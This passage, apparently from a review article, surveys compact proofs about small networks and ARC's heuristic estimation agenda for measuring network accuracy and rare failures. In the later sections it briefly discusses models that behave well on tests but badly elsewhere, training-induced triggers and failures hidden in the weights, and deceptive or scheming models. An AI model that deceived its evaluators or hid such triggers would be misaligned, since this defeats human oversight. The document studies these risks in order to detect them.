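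The table gives results averaged over the 151 models. The last column shows the bound without the first trick for the basic sub-cubic proof, and without the second trick for the proofs listed below it.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Without the trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | – |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | – |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 34.9% |
| With attention scores approximated | 2²² | 67.5% | 28.4% |
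| With the last number's direct effect approximated | 2²¹ | 63.3% | 0.0003% |
| With both approximated | 2²¹ | 61.0% | 0.0003% |
| With both approximated, and the matrices behind the attention scores kept separate | 2²¹ | 28.3% | – |

A guarantee of 0.0003 percent covers about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs, probably ones in which all four numbers are the same.

### Compared with always answering 63

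A model that ignored its input and always answered 63 would be right in 6.1 percent of cases, because that is how often the largest of four random numbers is 63 (1 − (63/64)⁴). Most of these proofs are informative because they guarantee an accuracy of at least 28.3 percent, which rules out such a model. A guarantee of 3 in a million is vacuous for any practical purpose.

The guarantees also cover the model's final answers on every possible input, whereas most certificates for language models cover tiny regions around a few prompts. The accuracy figures weight all inputs equally, but the proofs bound groups of inputs separately, so one can reweight the groups for another distribution. However, the argument uses exact real numbers, and Gross and colleagues leave the effect of rounding for later work.

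They also applied the proofs to models that find the largest of 5, 10 or 20 numbers. With 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3 took. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4 percent.

Always answering 63 succeeds more often as the inputs get longer, and with 20 numbers it is right 27 percent of the time. The loosest of the non-vacuous proofs guarantee about 32 percent accuracy at that length, which is only slightly better.

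### Understanding, length and tightness

Gross and colleagues measure how much understanding a proof uses by counting its unexplained dimensions, the numbers that have to be looked up because the explanation doesn't supply them. Brute force treats the model as a table of 64 logits for each of 16.8 million inputs, or about a billion numbers. The cubic proof leaves about 16,000 numbers unexplained and the sub-cubic proofs leave between 4,000 and 8,000, so shorter proofs tend to use more understanding.

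Proofs that rely more on an understanding of the model also tend to give looser bounds. Gross and colleagues attribute this to compression, since an explanation that leaves out more detail will usually lose some accuracy, however good it is. Among proofs of similar length, a more accurate explanation gives a tighter bound. For example, many of the sub-cubic proofs treat the matrix of attention scores as having rank one, meaning that every row is a multiple of the same row. These proofs gave tighter bounds for models where this was closer to true. In one group of proofs, this closeness accounted for 41 percent of the variation in the bound.

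### Structureless errors

The matrix of attention scores is close to rank one in all the models. Its largest singular value is about 7,800 and its second largest is about 13. This agrees with the explanation that the head simply gives larger numbers higher scores.

The matrix is the product of four smaller ones, two from the embeddings and two from the head. Multiplying them together would show how small the remaining error is, but a shorter proof has to avoid this step. It can instead approximate each matrix separately and then bound the combined effect of what the approximations leave out.

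The table gives several upper bounds on how much the leftover part could change the difference between two attention scores in the model that Gross and colleagues studied most closely. Raising a number by one step changes its score by about 7, so the last column gives each bound divided by 7.

| Method | Bound on the change | Equivalent steps |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying everything out (exact) | 1.85 | 0.3 |
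| Row-difference trick after multiplying some of the matrices | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Spectral norm of the multiplied leftover part | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Product of four spectral norms | 43 | 6 |
| Row-difference trick on all four matrices | 97 | 14 |
| Product of four Frobenius norms | 2,732 | 390 |

The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, takes less computation than the spectral norm. But using it here leaves a possible error of 390 steps, and the numbers 0 and 63 are only 63 steps apart, so the proof can't show that the head prefers larger numbers at all.

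The four leftover matrices look like random noise, and their largest effects don't line up. To use this fact, a proof would have to establish it, and the obvious way is to multiply the matrices. Gross and colleagues call such errors structureless and suspect that many networks have no short explanation for why these errors stay small. They suggest replacing worst-case bounds with estimates of typical behavior, which the next section covers.

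The difficulty will probably grow with depth. This model has only one layer, and multiplying just four matrices already makes the loosest bound about 1,500 times the true error.

### Testing rival explanations of the same network

Compact proofs can also help choose between explanations. *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2025) studies networks with one hidden layer that learn to combine rearrangements of five objects. Each network takes two of the 120 possible rearrangements and outputs the result of performing one after the other. Two earlier papers, by Chughtai and colleagues and by Stander and colleagues, had given conflicting accounts of how such networks work.

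The new explanation is geometric. Each neuron works with two points from a small set, such as five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions. Rearranging the objects only rearranges these points. An ideal network has a neuron for every pair of points, so changing the input only changes the order in which the network adds the neurons' contributions. The right answer therefore leads by the same margin for all 14,400 pairs of inputs, and one run of the ideal network is enough to find that margin.

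The proof then bounds how far the trained network's logits can be from the ideal network's. Suppose that on some input, the right answer's logit leads by 4 in the ideal network. If the difference between the networks can reduce this lead by at most 3, the trained network gets that input right. The guaranteed accuracy is the share of inputs that pass this test.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks. Their proof guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 of them and took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. A proof they based on Stander and colleagues' explanation guaranteed 0 percent accuracy for every network. The ideal network in that proof favored the right answers, but it was too far from the trained network.

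The new explanation also gave a bound of 0 percent for nearly half of the networks. Wu and colleagues inspected the weights and found that 45 networks differed from the explanation, some because they lacked neurons for certain pairs of points. The average bound for the other 55 was 91.7 percent, so the failures were mostly on networks that worked differently.

An older kind of test, intervening on a network's activations and measuring the effect, was less discriminating. Stander and colleagues had used it to support their explanation. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network that couldn't work the way Stander and colleagues proposed, and the effects were in the same direction as before. The interventions could therefore seem to support an explanation that was false for that network.

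The geometric explanation also accounts for why networks learn some sets of points more often than others with the same number of dimensions, a fact the proof doesn't use. The sets they learn more often are smaller and need fewer neurons. A set of 5 points needs 25 neurons to cover every pair, while a set of 10 needs 100.

### Neurons that approximate an integral

Another test case is a one-layer transformer for addition modulo 59, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 59. Earlier researchers had explained most of this type of model, but not how its feed-forward block works. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the block approximates an integral.

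The model represents each number as an angle, so adding numbers amounts to adding angles. Attention averages two points on a circle, which gives a point in the direction of half the sum of their angles. The feed-forward block then has to double this angle. If s is the sum of the two input angles and t is the angle of a possible answer, then

∫ ReLU(cos(s/2 + φ)) cos(t + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(s − t),

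where φ goes from −π to π. The right-hand side is largest when t = s, so the right answer gets the highest score. Each neuron has its own value of φ, and its output weights use almost exactly twice that angle. Adding up the neurons is therefore like estimating the area under a curve with rectangles.

The model uses four scales for its angles, with a separate group of neurons for each. Yip and colleagues bound the error using the fact that the curve's slope never exceeds 2. The curve therefore can't move far from a rectangle's height within a narrow rectangle, so the spacing of the neurons' angles limits the error for all inputs at once. The bound includes another term for neurons that don't exactly double the angle. The number of operations is proportional to the number of neurons plus the number of possible answers, or 512 + 59.

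The bound on the relative error was between 0.48 and 0.70, depending on the scale, while the true error was between 0.03 and 0.05. The bound is loose because overestimates in one part of the curve partly cancel underestimates in another, and Yip and colleagues know of no efficient way to account for this.

They call a bound non-vacuous if it is below 1, a weak standard that even their naive bound of 0.85 meets. When they repeated the analysis on models trained from other random starting points, the median bound was 0.40 in the cases where the integral was a good approximation, which is better than 0.85 but still far from the true error.

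These figures are bounds on the error in one part of the computation, not on the model's error rate. When the two input angles are nearly opposite, their average is close to the center of the circle, and the signal from the integral almost disappears. The model then relies on a weaker signal at twice the frequency to give the right answer. The bound doesn't cover this second signal, so it doesn't guarantee any particular accuracy.

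### Using proofs to grade explanations

Brute force is practical for all three tasks in their original form, so nobody needs a compact proof to know how accurate these models are. The proofs are more useful for judging explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, compare several interpretability methods by criteria from the philosophy of science. They consider compact proofs promising because the tightness of the bound measures an explanation's accuracy and the length of the proof measures its simplicity. Jaburi also co-wrote the study of rearrangements.

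Under this test, a false explanation can't produce a false guarantee. Wu and colleagues require the checking program to return a valid bound whatever explanation it receives, so an inaccurate explanation can only loosen the bound. Causal abstraction lacks this protection, because a sufficiently flexible alignment map can make almost any network appear to implement a given algorithm. Proof length also matters, because brute force gives an exact bound without any explanation.

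However, a loose bound is not good evidence that an explanation is false. Wu and colleagues derived a bound of 0 percent from Stander and colleagues' account of the network, but they say the account contains real observations. They also acknowledge that they may have made unnecessarily pessimistic assumptions when turning it into a bound.

When researchers use a bound to grade an explanation of a model, the grade depends partly on the skill of whoever writes the proof. In the largest-number task, the row-difference trick raised one guarantee from about 3 in a million to 63.3 percent. The trick is a fact about matrices that holds for any network, so the improvement required no new understanding of the model. Comparing two explanations by their bounds is therefore fair only if both proofs are about equally well made, which is hard to establish.

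### Larger models

All these examples are one-layer networks whose tasks have exact mathematical definitions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe getting informative bounds for much larger models as an open problem. Gross and colleagues had already argued in 2024 that success would depend largely on whether interpretability can scale, because a proof has to start from an accurate explanation of the network.

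This is convincing for the networks that had missing neurons, where the failed proofs led researchers to real gaps in their explanation, but less convincing for structureless errors. If the leftover parts of a network are random, there may be nothing more to explain, so a researcher could understand everything important about the model and still be unable to prove a useful bound.

Another obstacle is that each proof has to be written by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* calls this the main bottleneck for larger models, but its own crosscoder-based bounds are still vacuous for a full model.

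Engineers can also change a model to make it easier to verify, as Somani did with the quotation-mark circuit. The resulting proof applies only to the modified model.

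## Heuristic estimates in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to replace proofs about large networks with estimates. It supported the work on compact proofs for the largest-number task, then explained in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) why it doesn't expect such proofs to scale. An estimate can come much closer to the truth than a bound, but it guarantees nothing, because new information can overturn it.

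### The argument against proofs

A proof has to allow for the worst case in every interaction between a network's parts, including interactions irrelevant to the behavior in question. ARC sees this problem in Gross and colleagues' results, where the best available bound gets looser as the proofs get shorter.

The structureless errors in the largest-number model probably do little harm, but a short proof can't rely on this. ARC argues more generally that a lack of structure is usually very hard to prove. For example, if the digits of π behave like random digits, a tenth of them are zeros, but proving this seems out of reach. ARC gives other examples from number theory, cryptography and physics, and concludes that provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal.

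The argument moves from π to neural networks by analogy, and mathematicians do sometimes prove a lack of structure. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 post by an ARC researcher, gives the example of whole numbers with an even number of prime factors. A one-line argument that treats each number as a coin flip suggests that about half of all whole numbers have this property. Mathematicians have proved this, but the proof requires fairly advanced techniques.

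Engineers can also change a network to make it easier to verify, an option that number theorists lack. ARC's argument is strongest for networks trained without regard to verification, including today's large language models.

### Assuming independence until someone finds a connection

ARC instead assumes by default that there is no structure, makes a best guess, and revises it when someone points out structure. Christiano, Neyman and Xu called this default the presumption of independence in a 2022 paper. In the simplest case, it means estimating the average of a product as the product of the averages unless there is a known reason not to. A heuristic explanation is an argument for an estimate made in this way, based on the structure found so far.

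Suppose the explained part of a model gives the right answer a lead of 5, and 100 small errors each raise or lower that lead by 0.1. In the worst case they all lower it, by 10 in total, so a proof that bounds each error separately can't show that the model is right. If the signs are independent and equally likely, the errors cancel the lead only about once in 3.5 million cases. But if one hidden cause gives all 100 errors the same sign, the model is wrong half the time, while an estimate that assumes independence is still about one in 3.5 million.

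Gabriel Wu, then a visitor at ARC, drafted a heuristic explanation for the largest-number model. It roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them. According to ARC, its estimates are much closer to the model's true accuracy than the proved bounds are. Apart from brute force, the best proved bound averaged 95.3 percent, compared with a true accuracy of 99.9 percent. The comparison somewhat favors the estimate, because a lower bound can't exceed the true accuracy, while an estimate can.

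ARC also wants its estimates to be "mechanistic", meaning that they are derived from the network's structure without assuming that unseen inputs resemble the ones already checked. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a network that takes n bits as input. A simple argument suggests that its average output is 0, but it outputs 1 on all 100 inputs that someone checks. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimate would be 100/2ⁿ, counting only the 100 known cases, until someone finds a reason for the other outputs to be 1 too. ARC is this strict because a capable model might behave well on every test and badly elsewhere. It acknowledges that it has no formal definition of "mechanistic".

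### Surprise accounting

ARC judges a heuristic explanation by its total surprise, measured in bits, where lower is better. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a correct guess about a coin flip carries one bit. The total is the surprise of the explanation itself, which grows with the number of coincidences it relies on, plus the surprise that remains after accepting it.

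ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. Its top and bottom halves each have seven AND or OR gates and receive the same inputs, and a final gate combines their outputs. The wiring looks random, yet the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible input combinations. Without an explanation, each output is like a coin flip and carries one bit of surprise, so the total is 256 bits.

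Specifying that the final gate is an OR rather than an AND takes 1 bit. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of its four input combinations, so each TRUE output now carries log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits.

The NOT gates also follow a pattern. Fifteen connections in the top half have counterparts in the bottom half. For the eight that carry the circuit's inputs, exactly one connection of each pair has a NOT gate. For the other seven, both have one or neither does. Describing this pattern takes 15 bits and shows that the two halves start from opposite inputs. Opposite inputs give opposite outputs if two matching gates have different types, and outputs that agree half the time if the gates have the same type. As long as the gate types seem random, the correlation between the halves therefore shrinks from −1 to −0.5, −0.25 and finally −0.125. The final gate then outputs TRUE with probability 0.75 + 0.25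 × 0.125 = 0.78125.

In the last pattern, every AND in the top half matches an OR in the bottom half, and every OR matches an AND. Checking the seven pairs takes 7 bits. The bottom half is therefore the opposite of the top half, so one of them is always TRUE and no surprise remains.

| Structure pointed out | Surprise of the explanation | Remaining surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
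| Final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Only the last explanation is a proof. Someone who had noticed only the final OR gate would have guessed that 64 of the 256 inputs give FALSE, but none do. Noticing the pattern of NOT gates improved the total score by less than a tenth of a bit, even though the full explanation depends on that pattern. Progress toward an explanation may therefore not show up in the score until late.

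ARC compares the total with the amount of selection that produced the behavior. ARC built this circuit by choosing the top half at random and making the bottom half its negation, so a better explanation probably doesn't exist. For a cryptographic hash function, by contrast, the best explanation might treat the output as random.

### Estimating the average output of a random network

ARC's most developed result concerns multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks that alternate weight matrices and nonlinearities. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to estimate the average output of one network, with random weights and n neurons per layer, over random Gaussian inputs without running it on any of them. The usual method, Monte Carlo sampling, averages the outputs of N runs. Its mean squared error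 is the variance of the output divided by N, so halving the typical error takes four times as many runs.

Their method, cumulant propagation, carries summary statistics called cumulants through the network layer by layer. The first-order cumulants are the neurons' means, and the second-order ones are their variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants are all zero for a Gaussian distribution, so they measure departures from one. A weight matrix W turns a mean vector μ into Wμ and a covariance matrix Σ into WΣWᵀ, and similar rules apply to higher orders. The method approximates the nonlinearity by the first few terms of a series of polynomials.

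The two-neuron network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) shows what this truncation can lose. Let x be Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, so each hidden neuron has a variance of 0.341 after the ReLU. For two neurons whose inputs have correlation ρ, the covariance after the ReLU is

ρ/4 + ρ²/(4π) + ρ⁴/(48π) + …

Both neurons receive the same x, so ρ = 1 and the full series for their covariance sums to 0.341. The variance of the output is then 0.341 + 0.341 − 2 × 0.341 = 0, which is correct. With only the first term, the covariance is 0.25 and the estimated variance is 0.18. Treating the neurons as independent gives an estimated variance of 0.68.

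In a wide random network, the correlation between two different neurons is typically around 1/√n, or 1/16 for 256 neurons. The second term is then 2 percent of the first, so dropping it has little effect. But a neuron's correlation with itself is 1 at any width, so Wu and colleagues separately calculate the terms in which a neuron appears more than once. When they removed this correction and a related one, the error no longer fell as the networks got wider.

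With both corrections, tracking cumulants up to order K gives a mean squared error proportional to 1/n^K in wide networks. Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers, their fastest version reaches a given error with about 1/n of the computation that sampling needs. The theorem assumes polynomial activation functions and a target mean squared error of at most about 1/n². Wu and colleagues expect it to extend to ReLU, which they used in most experiments.

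The researchers tested networks with 256 neurons per layer and ran each one about 17 billion times to establish the true averages. With two hidden layers, the best versions of their method were around 1,000 times as efficient as sampling, and with four, around 10 to 100 times. With eight, they were less efficient than sampling once K reached 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, sampling is often faster in running time because the researchers made no serious attempt to optimize their code.

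The theorem is proved, but it only bounds an average over random weights. If the mean squared error is ε², at most 1 percent of random networks can have an error above 10ε. The theorem does not bound the error for a particular trained network.

### Rare outputs and deeper networks

Estimates of this kind would be most valuable for rare events, which sampling usually misses. Wu and colleagues changed the last nonlinearity of a random network to output 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is a small probability. Using about as much compute as 5,695 runs of the network, their method estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a relative error below 30 percent. It beat the other methods they tried until the probabilities fell to nearly 1 in 57 million. At either probability, guessing zero would be more accurate than sampling 5,695 times.

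The group earlier tried to estimate the probability of rare outputs in small trained transformers. *Low probability estimation*, a 2025 talk on that work, reports that methods using the models' internals beat naive sampling but not every rival method. The group then turned to random MLPs, where it could work out the theory.

Even for random weights, Wu and colleagues don't know how to match sampling when networks are very deep, or when they are narrow and the required error is very small. In June 2026, ARC announced a contest to improve on its methods and said it strongly expected the best algorithms to avoid sampling entirely. The first phase used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons. The second, which closed on October 17, used networks with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026).

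One first-phase entry, *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026), did well by running every network on the same fixed set of inputs, spaced to give the exact average of any polynomial up to degree 5 on a sphere. Its mean squared error was 2.7 times lower than the Monte Carlo reference's, and its adjusted contest score was 4.2 times lower. This shows that random sampling is a weak baseline at this depth, but it doesn't refute ARC's prediction about the best possible algorithm.

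### Trained networks

Cumulant propagation is accurate when low-order cumulants carry most of the information. This holds in a random network, but ARC acknowledges that specific higher-order cumulants can become much more important in a trained one. Gradient descent can also create strong correlations between neurons, as in the two-neuron network. In one of their weaker results, Wu and colleagues trained a small network to imitate a random one by minimizing their estimate of the difference between the two. This was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, and they suggest these correlations as a reason.

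ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, some of which find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The simplest of these that ARC analyzes has 10 parameters and reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁. The difference between its two logits is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where the coefficients are positive and depend on which of six regions the inputs fall in. In four regions, the coefficients guarantee the right answer. In the other two, the coefficients are equal to within about 1 part in 2,048, which implies an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Detecting errors this rare by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs. By ARC's count, the explanation has a total surprise of about 40 bits, most of it from the near-equality of the coefficients.

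Checking every region quickly becomes impractical because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. For a network with 32 parameters, the researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the work, and their estimate was roughly as efficient as sampling. They also studied a 432-parameter network that takes ten numbers as input and is 95.3 percent accurate. They worked out what 5 of its 16 hidden neurons compute and used the idea to design a larger network by hand that is 99 percent accurate, but they couldn't turn it into a competitive estimate for the trained network. Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, said in the discussion of *Returning to ARC* that the group still can't explain even the simplest networks to its own standard.

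ARC plans to build the explanation during training. A random network needs no explanation, and each training step changes the weights only slightly, so a second algorithm could record new structure as it appears. ARC conjectures that this would take about as much computation as the training itself. It also conjectures that a mechanistic estimator using the recorded structure would be at least as accurate as sampling for the same computation, which it calls the matching sampling principle. In 2025, ARC reported substantial progress, but no complete solution, for networks with one very wide hidden layer in which training changes only the final weights.

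### Failures that nobody has pointed out

In another example from ARC, a catastrophe happens only if three conditions hold together, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 1 in 10¹⁸, and about 3 million samples are enough to reach that estimate. A proof that uses only the three separate rates can't give a bound below one in a million, because the conditions might always occur together. If training has made a single trigger cause all three, the proved bound still holds, but the estimate is too low by a factor of a trillion.

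ARC answers that such a link would have a cause, which an explanation could describe. This follows from a more general idea called the no-coincidence principle, which holds that if a computation does something that a simple heuristic argument makes very unlikely, there is a structural reason for it. But people might never find that reason. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* notes that most cryptographers think a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient method could learn more from its code than from its outputs. If a network's weights hid a failure this way, studying the finished network would be hopeless. The post gives this as a reason to watch training, before anything is hidden. That would require the developer's cooperation from the start, so it wouldn't help someone who receives only the finished weights.

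David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, questioned the plan in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025). Some of a language model's behavior reflects brute facts about its data, such as "Obama" following "Barack", which no analysis of the weights can derive. An explanation has to take such facts as given without also taking "the model behaves well when asked" as given, because a deceptive model could behave well when asked too. Matolcsi also doubted that the search for explanations would cover hidden scheming, which may not affect performance in training, while leaving out countless other irrelevant details.

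Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC now aims to explain all the structure a model has learned, so it no longer has to choose what to explain. It would take only facts about the data as given, preferably simple ones. The Obama fact takes up a tiny share of a model's parameters, whereas a rule that the model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself. This position is clearer than the one Matolcsi criticized, but it makes the task more ambitious, and ARC hasn't yet done it even for a model with 432 parameters.

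Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice president of research, thought one of the most serious objections was that an estimate's error could obscure a very small probability. For example, an estimate that may be off by 0.001 can't distinguish a failure rate of zero from one of 1 in 10,000. Christiano gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete.

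### Keeping the guarantee and narrowing the claim

Researchers can also respond to loose bounds by proving narrower claims. Somani argues for exact claims about one mechanism on a bounded domain, and the proofs for small controllers show that such guarantees can matter in practice. A proof that covers every permitted state of a drone includes failures nobody has thought of, and a heuristic estimate can't guarantee that coverage.

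A commenter on *A Bird's Eye View of ARC's Research* suggested a different compromise, that ARC should improve and validate the assumptions behind statistical analyses of models instead of seeking a universal theory. An ARC researcher called this probably the best critique of the agenda so far. Some of Zhang and colleagues' certificates for GPT-2 were false, which shows why validation matters. Those certificates rest on sampled error estimates, so ARC's rule against assuming that unseen cases resemble seen ones would have excluded them.

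Narrowing the domain doesn't answer ARC's main question of how often a powerful model would cause a catastrophe on the inputs it will actually receive. Both a proof and ARC's estimates would first need mathematical definitions of the inputs and the catastrophe. One proposal is to use a trained classifier to define a catastrophe and a generative network to supply the inputs. But critics in the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* pointed out that the generative network must learn from real data, so its behavior would need explaining too.
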